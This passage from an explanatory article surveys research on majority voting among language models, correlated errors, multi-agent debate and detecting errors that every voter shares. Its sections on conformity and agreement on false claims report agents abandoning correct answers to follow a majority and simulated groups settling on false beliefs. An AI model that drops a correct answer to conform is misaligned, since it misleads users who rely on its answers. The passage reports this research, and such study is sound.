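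The mixed average beat every model's own average on just three tasks. Two of these were share prices that all three models underestimated in their own runs, so the improvement could not have come from the models' errors cancelling out. The mixed average used fresh runs, which happened to be closer. The third task, restaurant spending per person, was the only one of the three where GPT-5 guessed too high and Claude too low. The mixed average was off by 6.00% on that task, compared with 6.08% for Gemini's own average.

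### 125 votes from five open models

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion than Liu. For each question with two possible answers, they pooled 25 answers from each of five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, giving 125 votes. Neither a majority vote nor four more elaborate rules consistently beat the average accuracy of a single sample.

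This sounds worse for voting than failing to beat the best model, but three of the four question sets could hardly have shown a benefit:

- One asked about events after the models' training data ended. Single samples were right about half the time, so there was little knowledge for a vote to collect.
- Another had 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, on which single samples from the five models were right only 10% to 28% of the time. The exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models could answer, which probably left many whose obvious answer is wrong. Condorcet's formula predicts that voting makes such results worse.
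- On Com2Sense, a test of common sense, the figures are hard to reconcile. Samples from gpt-oss-120b were right 65.0% of the time, yet the model's majority answer was right on only 41.2% of questions. Both can be true only if its samples were often almost evenly split, but then the majority answer should have changed easily between runs, and on this benchmark it almost never did.

The remaining set, BoolQ, has factual questions that the models answered correctly 61% to 80% of the time. A vote among one model's own samples changed its accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 points. With 100 questions, such differences could easily be due to chance.

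Raising the temperature does little to correct an error that a model repeats. Going from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that temperature doesn't make samples independent. The result is also roughly what the formula for temperature predicts, because a higher temperature never changes which token is most likely. For a one-word answer, only chance can change which answer is most common. A model that reasons first has more chances to reach a different answer, which may be why gpt-oss-20b changed its answer most often, in 6.6% of cases.

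In another test, the researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall letter preferences would produce, and 1 when they always agree. A shared preference for one letter therefore can't explain the result, but a shared habit might, such as choosing a letter that appears in the string. The test shows that models can agree without drawing on shared knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often they make the same factual error.

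Data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that voting on mathematics problems helps more when the wrong answers are scattered. On problems where a model's most common answer was wrong, a single wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME, where Liu's panel gained most. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue instead that voting works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. That explanation fits less well, because neither Wang and colleagues' original vote nor Liu's panel used a verifier.

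### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The case against voting looks stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper concludes that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that voting doesn't help because they tend to get the same questions wrong.

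However, the average accuracy of the 15 models was 74.6%. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would probably have been more accurate than a model picked at random.

The vote lost to Gemini partly because the models shared errors and partly because their accuracies were very unequal, ranging from 57.7% to 90.5%. Eight of the 15 models scored below 73%, and those eight were a majority, so they could outvote the seven strongest models even when all seven were right.

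The 98.4% is also about what random guessing would produce. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would pick the right one $1-0.75^{15}$ of the time, or 98.7%, so a right answer somewhere in a panel this large is no evidence that the panel can identify it.

### When two models overrule the best

In a three-model vote on questions with two options, the result differs from the best model's answer only when the other two models both disagree with it. The vote is therefore more accurate than the best model only if the other two are right in more than half of those cases.

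Suppose the best model is wrong on 10% of questions and the other two on 20% each. The table compares independent errors with one possible pattern of correlated ones, in which each pair of models has an error correlation between 0.3 and 0.4:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Others correct the best model | 6.4% of questions | 2.0% |
| Others wrongly overrule it | 3.6% | 6.3% |
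| Error rate of the vote | 7.2% | 14.3% |

A majority vote among three models beats the best single model when their errors are independent, but does worse than that model when their errors are correlated. With correlated errors, the other two models are seldom both right when the best model is wrong, and they more often outvote it with the same mistake when it is right.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim tested every combination of three models from a pool of 30 on MMLU-Pro. The vote beat the best member in 404 of 4,060 combinations, or about 10%. It did so in 4.7% of combinations on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.6% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several texts. On average, the vote was less accurate than the best member by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.7 on TruthfulQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue.

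Two choices put the vote at somewhat of a disadvantage in these numbers. Kim identified the best member from the same questions used to score the vote, so luck may have inflated that model's score. The vote was also counted as wrong whenever fewer than two models were right, although breaking three-way ties at random would sometimes have produced the correct answer. Still, neither effect seems large enough to turn a 10% win rate into a majority.

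Kim's paper also contains an exact formula for the error rate of a three-model vote:

$$\text{vote error} = 3D - 2F$$

Here $D$ is the share of questions that two models both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ is the share that all three get wrong. Adding the shares for the three pairs counts each question that all three models get wrong three times, so the formula subtracts two of those counts. In the correlated example, $D$ is 7.4% and $F$ is 4.0%, which again gives 14.3%.

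### Panels of equally good models

If all the models are equally accurate, the best one is no better than the average and the vote has an easier target. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) includes a proof of how much error remains in a very large vote under these conditions. It assumes that a model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold. If each model has error rate $e$ and the scores of any two have correlation $r$, the vote's error rate approaches

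$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $e = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$, this is about 14%. (A correlation of 0.6 between the scores corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37.) The vote would therefore remove nearly a third of the errors but could never remove the rest, however many models joined.

Chen found a smaller gain in practice. On MMLU-Pro, combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy did 2.7 points better, on average, than combining three samples from the best one. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across all 60 ways of splitting the data. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points and wasn't statistically significant. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models, regardless of accuracy, the vote averaged 10 points below the trio's best model on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on easier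 benchmarks.

Tieman and Markou compared panels of unusually varied models with other panels of the same ability. The varied panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right ones on nine, but most of the differences were around one question in 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, the varied panels left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered, giving 4.3 fewer wrong answers but also 1.2 fewer right ones.

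### A ceiling on every vote

The all-wrong rate, $\beta$, limits any vote, however weighted, and any router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. Chen states the limit as

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1-\beta$$

The most that any such method can gain over the best model is therefore the best model's error rate minus $\beta$. Chen measured both on three tasks, with these results (the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

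| Task | Models | Questions | Best model | All-wrong rate | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) | 11.2 points |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) | 9.6 points |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% (0% to 3%) | 15.4 points |

All results fell far short of the maximum possible gain. On a separate set of easier benchmarks, the best of four routers captured only 9% of the possible gain, with an interval that included zero. GPT-5-mini, acting as a router, sent every question to the model that was best overall.

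The 100% ceiling on GPQA comes largely from the multiple-choice format, because with 52 models and four options, at least one model will nearly always choose correctly. Chen tested this by removing the options and asking 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five models compared with the official ones. All 18 models were wrong on 12.7% of the 79 questions with a complete set of answers (interval 6.2% to 22.0%).

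The all-wrong rate depends heavily on how many of the five judges must approve an answer for it to count as right. It is 3.8% if one approval is enough and 24.1% if all five are required, and it is above zero under every rule. The 51 questions left out were harder on average, so the rate for the full set may be higher.

### Why pairwise correlation can't give the ceiling

Even with three models, pairwise correlation doesn't determine the all-wrong rate, and in large panels the difference can be enormous. Suppose that in one pool every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and on the others each model errs independently 20% of the time. In a second pool, difficulty varies smoothly between questions, as in Liu's formula. Both pools can have an average error rate of 24% and an error correlation of 0.17:

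| Number of models | All wrong, with 5% of questions that defeat every model | All wrong, with smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.17% |
| 67 | 5.0% | 0.0003% |

Measurements on pairs of models could not distinguish these two pools. Adding models to the first stops helping almost immediately, while in the second, nearly every question eventually gets a right answer from at least one model. Chen's 67 models lie somewhere in between, since all 67 failed together on more than twice as many MATH-500 problems as their pairwise correlations predicted. Liu checked the formula for unanimous errors only on panels of four, so it may greatly underestimate these errors for large panels.

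A developer can measure the all-wrong rate directly by running the panel on questions with known answers. Because the rate is small, a precise estimate requires many questions. Chen's figure for MATH-500 is based on 17 problems, and the programming figure is based on five.

### How many of the all-wrong questions are faulty?

Mistakes in the test should be concentrated among the questions that every model gets wrong. When the official answer is wrong, good models that answer correctly are all marked wrong.

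Faulty or ambiguous questions caused most of the near-unanimous errors that Bradley found on MMLU-Pro. In the Colombian test, all 15 models missed the same five questions. According to the paper, one of these depended on a document the models hadn't seen, another was ambiguous and a third concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. Two of the six unanimous GPQA errors that Liu examined were correct answers that had been marked wrong.

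If around ten of Chen's 17 all-wrong problems on MATH-500 had faulty answer keys, most of the excess over the predicted number would disappear. Chen corrected an earlier grading program that had misread long replies, but that wouldn't fix a wrong answer key. The free-response GPQA questions may also have several defensible answers, because they were written with four options that were then removed.

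The programming result is the best evidence that the ceiling is real. Chen kept only problems whose reference solution passed the tests, so every problem was known to be solvable, yet all 18 models failed on five of the 63. But these five were difficult, and the models may have failed in different ways.

### What decides whether the vote wins

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what they compare the vote with:

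| Vote | Compared with | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, four models on AIME 2024 | 32 samples from Qwen | +26.7 points |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | Average of the 15 | +9.7 |
| Chen, three similar models on MMLU-Pro | Three samples from the best model | +2.7 |
| Liu, four models on programming | Best of the four | −2.4 |
| Kim, three models on MMLU-Pro | Best of the three | −3.7 |
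| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | Best of the 15 | −6.2 |

A vote across different models does well against an average or arbitrarily chosen model, but it loses to the best one unless the models are of similar quality. Similar quality matters because each model gets one vote regardless of its accuracy. Adding another model to the best one helps only if it correctly answers questions the best one gets wrong, and a much weaker model rarely does.

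The result of a vote also depends on how widely the wrong answers are spread. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make unrelated mistakes seldom agree on a wrong answer, and two or three correct votes can win. Wrong votes coincide much more easily when a question has only four options. On the Colombian questions, models that failed mostly chose the same wrong option, and on a yes/no question every wrong vote goes to the same answer. Models can also agree on a wrong answer when many answers are possible. If asked for the opening year of the Port Ellery lighthouse, they could give hundreds of different wrong years, but if a popular website wrongly lists 1871, many of them will give that year.

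The right comparison depends on what the developer knows. Liu argues that people rarely know in advance which model is best, and that a vote then protects them from choosing a bad one. But Liu also recommends using a few hundred questions with known answers to predict how a panel will behave, and the same questions could identify the best model. The Colombian test's 305 questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than each of the other 14 models, but too few to show which of the next three, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, was most accurate. For a developer without access to Gemini, a vote among those three would have been worth testing.

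## What changes when agents talk before they vote?

A vote works best when no agent sees another's answer before giving its own. Many multi-agent systems instead let the agents discuss a question before voting. Discussion can correct a mistake that an immediate vote would have kept, but it can also spread one. In both cases the agents agree more after discussion, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

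### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described a procedure that much later work follows:

1. Each agent answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and a prompt asks it for an updated response.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a few rounds. If they still disagree, a majority vote usually settles the answer.

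In one of their examples, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 and the other correctly answered 595, so a vote at that point would have been a tie. After reading the correct solution, the first agent adopted its figure of 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another round, it also answered 595.

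Debate among three ChatGPT agents over two rounds scored 81.8% on arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On school mathematics, debate scored 85% and the vote 81%, a difference within the margin of error. Debate also used at least twice as many model calls as the three-way vote. On factual tasks, Du and colleagues compared debate only with single agents, so those results can't show whether debate did better than a vote would have.

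### Three right, two wrong

Suppose five agents are asked when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened. Three answer 1874, which is right, and two answer 1871. The agents then read one another's messages, and one or two of those who were right change their minds:

| Time of the vote | Votes for 1874 | Votes for 1871 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 | 2 | Right |
| After one agent has been swayed | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
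| After two agents have been swayed | 1 | 4 | Wrong |

If one agent switches from 1874 to the wrong answer, the result reverses. If a second agent switches, the wrong answer looks better supported than the right answer ever was, and only a method that overrules majorities, such as the one in *Minority Sentinel* (2026), could then recover 1874. Discussion can just as well correct a vote. If only two agents had started with 1874, persuading one more would have made it the majority answer.

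When agents read each other's answers, their errors also become dependent, even if they were independent at first. Suppose five agents answer a two-option question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is then right 68.3% of the time. Larger majorities are more likely to be right, at 60% for a 3–2 vote and 88% for a 5–0 vote.

Suppose that every agent reads all five answers and switches to the majority's. The vote returns the same answer as before and is still right 68.3% of the time, but every result is now 5–0, so a user can't tell how closely the agents were split at first. If the agents instead speak in turn and all copy the first speaker, the vote is right only 60% of the time. In both cases, the error correlation is 1 and the effective number of votes falls from five to one.

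### When agents only count answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that most of the benefit of debate comes from the vote. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, and it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it reads.

Suppose the urn holds $A$ balls, a share $p$ of them for the right answer, and the agent reads $N$ answers that are each right with probability $p$. The expected share after reading is

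$$\frac{Ap+Np}{A+N}=p$$

Any one debate may raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but on average the belief stays the same. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale.

The theorem assumes that the other agents' average belief equals the agent's own, which is true of identical agents that all read one another. More importantly, it assumes that an agent only counts answers, so a proof has the same effect on its belief as a bare guess. If sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, belief in the right answer should rise, so the theorem can't show that debate never helps.

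The model also implies that debate can make the vote slightly less accurate. Suppose five agents each begin with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the accuracy of the vote falls from 68.3% to 66.7% because all five have updated on the same answers.

Choi and colleagues found a drop in the same direction when they tested five agents on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for debates in which every agent read every other agent's answers:

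| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the loss after two rounds comes entirely from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% with an immediate vote to 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%. After five rounds, arithmetic accuracy was down to 67%, below a single agent's 81.4%. The martingale doesn't explain a drop that large, so debate seems to have spread errors on this task. Du and colleagues found the opposite on arithmetic with ChatGPT, which is a reason not to generalise from one model.

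Two changes to the debate rules raised accuracy. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's two-round average rose to 76.3%, about the level of the plain vote. When a program used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers, accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds. The second rule can't be used in practice, because nobody has the answer key, but the result shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon right answers.

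Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent advantage for debate over simpler single-agent strategies when they tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*.

### How a majority locks in

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, use a different model, in which repeated answers do more than add up. An agent reads the messages and infers the underlying idea, or concept, that best explains them. For a wrong concept $\theta'$ and the right one $\theta^*$, the odds after reading messages $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are

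$$\frac{P(\theta'\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}{P(\theta^*\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)}=\frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta^*)}\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P(z_j\mid\theta')}{P(z_j\mid\theta^*)}$$

where $P(\theta')$ and $P(\theta^*)$ are the agent's beliefs once it has read the question. If a message giving 1871 is twice as likely under the wrong concept, one such message doubles the odds and three multiply them by eight. As in Xie and colleagues' model, a copied message counts as much as an original one.

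They prove that as the number of similar answers grows without limit, the concept behind those answers determines what an agent says next, whatever the question and the other messages suggest. With ever more copies of one model, the most likely concept also stops changing from round to round. They also prove that the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end.

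These results assume that messages affect an agent's answer only through the concept the agent infers from them. A strong argument can therefore count for more than a bare answer, but enough repetition will outweigh it. Two of the theorems concern unlimited numbers of agents or answers, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a group of five.

In an experiment with GPT-3.5, Llama and Mistral models, agents read eleven messages and were more likely to give an answer when more of the messages contained it. Debate still helped in many of Estornell and Liu's tests. Six GPT-3.5 agents scored 88% on arithmetic after debate, compared with 53% for a single model, but Estornell and Liu did not report a score for voting without debate.

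### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

In August 2026, news sites reported that groups of up to 1,000 AI agents had reached agreement without any instruction to do so. The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026).

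Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose again. If $m$ is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, the probability that an agent chose the first was close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(\beta m)+1\bigr]$$

for nine of ten models. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly a model follows the majority. With a 60–40 split, $m$ is 0.2. At $\beta=1$ an agent then joins the majority about 60% of the time, much like the ball-counting agents of Choi and colleagues, and at $\beta=3$ about 77% of the time.

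A group of $N$ agents agrees quickly if $\beta$, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, exceeds roughly $\tfrac12\ln N$, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. Groups could reach quick agreement with up to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally followed the majority more strongly.

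For most models, $\beta$ fell as groups grew. If agents multiplied evidence as in Estornell and Liu's formula, $\beta$ would rise in proportion to group size. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the theorems to large groups, but it isn't a fair test of the theory, because other agents' arbitrary choices aren't evidence of anything.

More importantly, the choice had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether agents would give up a fact they know to follow the majority. A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), comes closer by using pairs of opinions in which the group already favours one. Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on the favoured opinion, but a large enough initial majority for the other opinion could lead a group to settle on that one instead. Whether this happened depended on the model and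 the pair of opinions.

### Agreement on false claims

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on claims that are either true or false, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar told each model that it had already given a certain probability for a claim, showed it another agent's probability, and measured its new probability.

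Dhayalkar derived a rule for each model's behaviour from the measurements and used it to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups usually ended up believing the false claims. The smallest model raised its probability by about 0.25 on false claims and 0.23 on true ones, so it was agreeing with almost anything. Size alone didn't prevent the problem, since groups based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 came to believe false claims, while those based on the 3-billion-parameter version rejected them.

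Groups of twelve real agents gave similar results. After eight rounds, the average probability for false claims was 0.73 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.79 with Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.14 with Llama 3.1 8B. Changing who talked to whom moved these averages by at most 0.11, whereas changing the model moved them by up to 0.82.

The title is still too strong. In Xie and colleagues' hub layouts, an error spread much further from the coordinator than from a worker. Dhayalkar's agents each started with their own position, so errors had no single place to enter, and the layout had less chance to matter.

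The researcher also assigned the agents their initial beliefs, and the agents exchanged probabilities in standard sentences without any evidence. The tests with real agents covered just two false claims. The results are good evidence that some small models move towards agreement when given opinions without evidence, but they don't show how often discussion would lead current large models to accept a false claim.

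### Unanimous after one round

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how quickly debate removes disagreement. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 291 pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after reading one another's verdicts and short extracts of reasoning. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

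Before the debate, at least one judge dissented on about two thirds of the panel's errors. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous. When nearly all verdicts are unanimous, the unanimous ones are hardly more reliable than the panel's verdicts overall.

When judges changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority. Conformity could explain this, but because the majority was usually right, judges correcting their own mistakes could also explain it. Shu therefore asked judges to reconsider without seeing any other verdicts, and this alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the other verdicts without the reasoning brought the figure to 91.5%. When the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of the changes still followed the displayed majority. The judges did conform, then, but most of the lost disagreement came from judging a second time.

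The sample also favours agreement, because Shu dropped any of the original 600 pieces of code for which a judge's reply was unreadable, and the judges had disagreed far more often about those.

### Debates that correct more than they spoil

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), which analysed 6,925 debates between three copies of one model on difficult multiple-choice questions. Compared with keeping the initial majority answer, debate corrected 804 wrong answers and turned 251 right answers wrong, raising the majority's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

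Some of these corrections may come from how the researchers counted votes. If all three agents gave different answers, the program chose the first in alphabetical order, which would often be wrong. If the agents later agreed on the right answer, that counted as a correction, even though no majority had first chosen a wrong one. This tie-breaking rule decided about 10% of the initial and final votes in the released part of the data.

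Models differed greatly in how often debate overturned their correct majorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but debate overturned 2.2% of Claude's correct majorities and 8.5% of Llama's. The average for six Qwen models was 25%. A weak model can gain a lot from debate because it starts with more errors to correct. GLM-4.6 was already right on 76% of questions, and debate overturned six of its correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones, so the effects nearly cancelled out.

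Li and colleagues also compared debate with private revision in reasoning models, starting both from the same initial answers. Debate produced more correct final answers, so the agents gained something from one another beyond the chance to revise.

That gain most plausibly comes from agents giving reasons that other agents can check. In the gem problem, anyone who reads "175 − 35 = 140" can verify it. Du and colleagues describe debates in which all the agents began with wrong answers and finished with the right one, which no vote could have done, but they give examples rather than a rate. In Shu's experiment, extracts of reasoning raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points compared with bare verdicts. For an obscure date, agents often have nothing to check unless one of them has found a source.

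### Facts that only one agent knows

Discussion may be essential when agents hold different information. Suppose four agents have all seen the same two web pages that date the Port Ellery lighthouse to 1871, and each has also found a different document that points to 1874. If all the evidence is equally reliable, every agent sees two items for 1871 and one for 1874, so an immediate vote is 4–0 for the wrong year. Together they have two items for 1871 and four for 1874, so sharing their evidence before the vote could lead them to the right year.

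Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The shared facts favoured the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent showed that the other was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

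Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. The agents could have found the right answer through discussion, but those from most models left out the decisive facts or gave them too little weight once a consensus had formed. Discussion can therefore help a group overcome misleading shared evidence, but it can also leave the group as wrong as an immediate vote would.

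### Results by type of task

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested whether the best way to end a discussion depends on the task. Three agents, all running on Llama 3 8B with different expert roles, either voted after about three rounds or kept talking until enough of them agreed on an answer. The table gives average scores, leaving out one voting method that often failed to reach a decision:

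| Task | Single agent, reasoning step by step | Discussion, then a vote | Discussion until consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
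| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The paper recommends consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, based on average advantages of 2.8 and 13.2 points respectively. The knowledge result is plausible because agents that must agree on a statement have more chances to notice a false detail, but the differences are small for a test with three runs. The reasoning result is weaker than it looks. Voting and consensus were practically equal on StrategyQA, and the large gap on MuSR arose because the small model often failed to follow the instructions under consensus. That gap disappeared with the larger Llama 3 70B, where either kind of discussion beat a single agent reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

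Both methods involve discussion, so the comparison doesn't show how an immediate vote would have done. Other tests in the paper suggest that less discussion is better. On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds before the vote. Making every agent write its own draft before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Letting agents see one another's previous solutions but no other messages raised it by 7.4 points.

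Kaesberg and colleagues attribute these gains to more varied answers. Independent drafts also let a developer store the answers and count the votes before the discussion begins. In the lighthouse example, a developer could see from the stored 3–2 result that the later 4–1 majority for 1871 depended on two agents changing their answers.

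## How can an error that every voter shares be caught?

Suppose five agents all answer that the Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1871. The vote is 5–0 whether or not they are right, so no way of counting the votes can show whether the date is correct. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for two models that judge claims without an answer key. However often the models agree, their verdicts alone cannot rule out that every claim they both accept is false.

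Catching a shared error therefore takes more information than the answers contain. Asking the models further questions or examining their reasoning can provide some of it, but the most reliable sources are outside the models.

### A claim and its opposite

A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without doing arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to measure part of the error that two models share.

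In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the error. In the other 4, they accept the false claim and reject the true one. A program without the answer key cannot distinguish those 4 pairs from pairs that the models got right.

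The researchers tried this on 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. The models' raw answers contradicted themselves in 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. This was partly because many of the models tend to answer "Yes" to almost anything. After a correction for that habit, the test exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors. It works worst on consistent models, which developers would most like to use. For example, a model that has learned the wrong year will accept "The lighthouse opened in 1871" and reject "The lighthouse did not open in 1871", so the test will miss its error.

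Rewording the question is another way to look for inconsistency. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* reports that a model can be confidently wrong on one question and confidently right on a reworded version that needs the same knowledge. Similarly, Simhi and colleagues found that irrelevant text can make a model miss questions it normally answers correctly. Agents given differently worded prompts may therefore disagree where identical prompts would produce a unanimous error, unless they have all learned the wrong fact.

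### Why a different model family may not help much

A developer might hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors on those claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

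$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Correlated errors make two models more likely to accept the same false claim. If each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of all false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, and even with independent errors it would be 4%.

One study measured average correlations between models within and across families. It used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true. The probes for both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing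 a particular pair on questions with known answers is far more informative than checking who built the models.

### Signals inside the models

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on, but averaged only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen, depending on the type of probe. With one type, the detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests, so it could steer a reviewer away from the errors.

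A detector that read only the better of the two models did at least as well as one that read both. An ordinary probe trained to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on the original datasets. A more accurate test of truth therefore found shared errors better than a classifier built specifically for them. All of these methods need access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give for their leading models. They also work well only with labelled claims similar to those they will check.

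### The surprisingly popular answer

Voters' predictions of one another's answers can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) discuss a rule that Prelec and colleagues introduced for human crowds in 2017. It picks the answer whose share of the vote most exceeds the share the crowd predicted.

Suppose 65 of 100 people say that the lighthouse opened in 1871 and 35 say 1874. Those who say 1871 know of no other date and expect only 10% of people to answer 1874. Those who say 1874 know that 1871 is a common mistake, so they expect only 30% to agree with them. On average, people expect 17% to answer 1874, but 35% do. This makes 1874 the surprisingly popular answer, so the rule picks it over the majority's answer of 1871.

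Ai and colleagues tested the rule on 16 panels of four models each. On MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions with four options, the rule did worse than a majority vote in all 16 panels. On UltraFeedback, where a model chooses the better of two replies, the rule did better than a majority vote in 15 panels. The researchers argue that models lack the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people.

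However, the test left out an important part of the rule, which is asking the models what others would answer. The researchers instead calculated expectations from how often the models' answers had matched across the whole dataset. The rule works in the lighthouse example because some voters know about a specific mistake, and an average over thousands of other questions doesn't contain that knowledge. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the models made their own predictions about each question.

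### Weighting votes by accuracy

Ai and colleagues had more success with giving accurate models more weight. If the models' answers are independent given the right one, the best weight for a model with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

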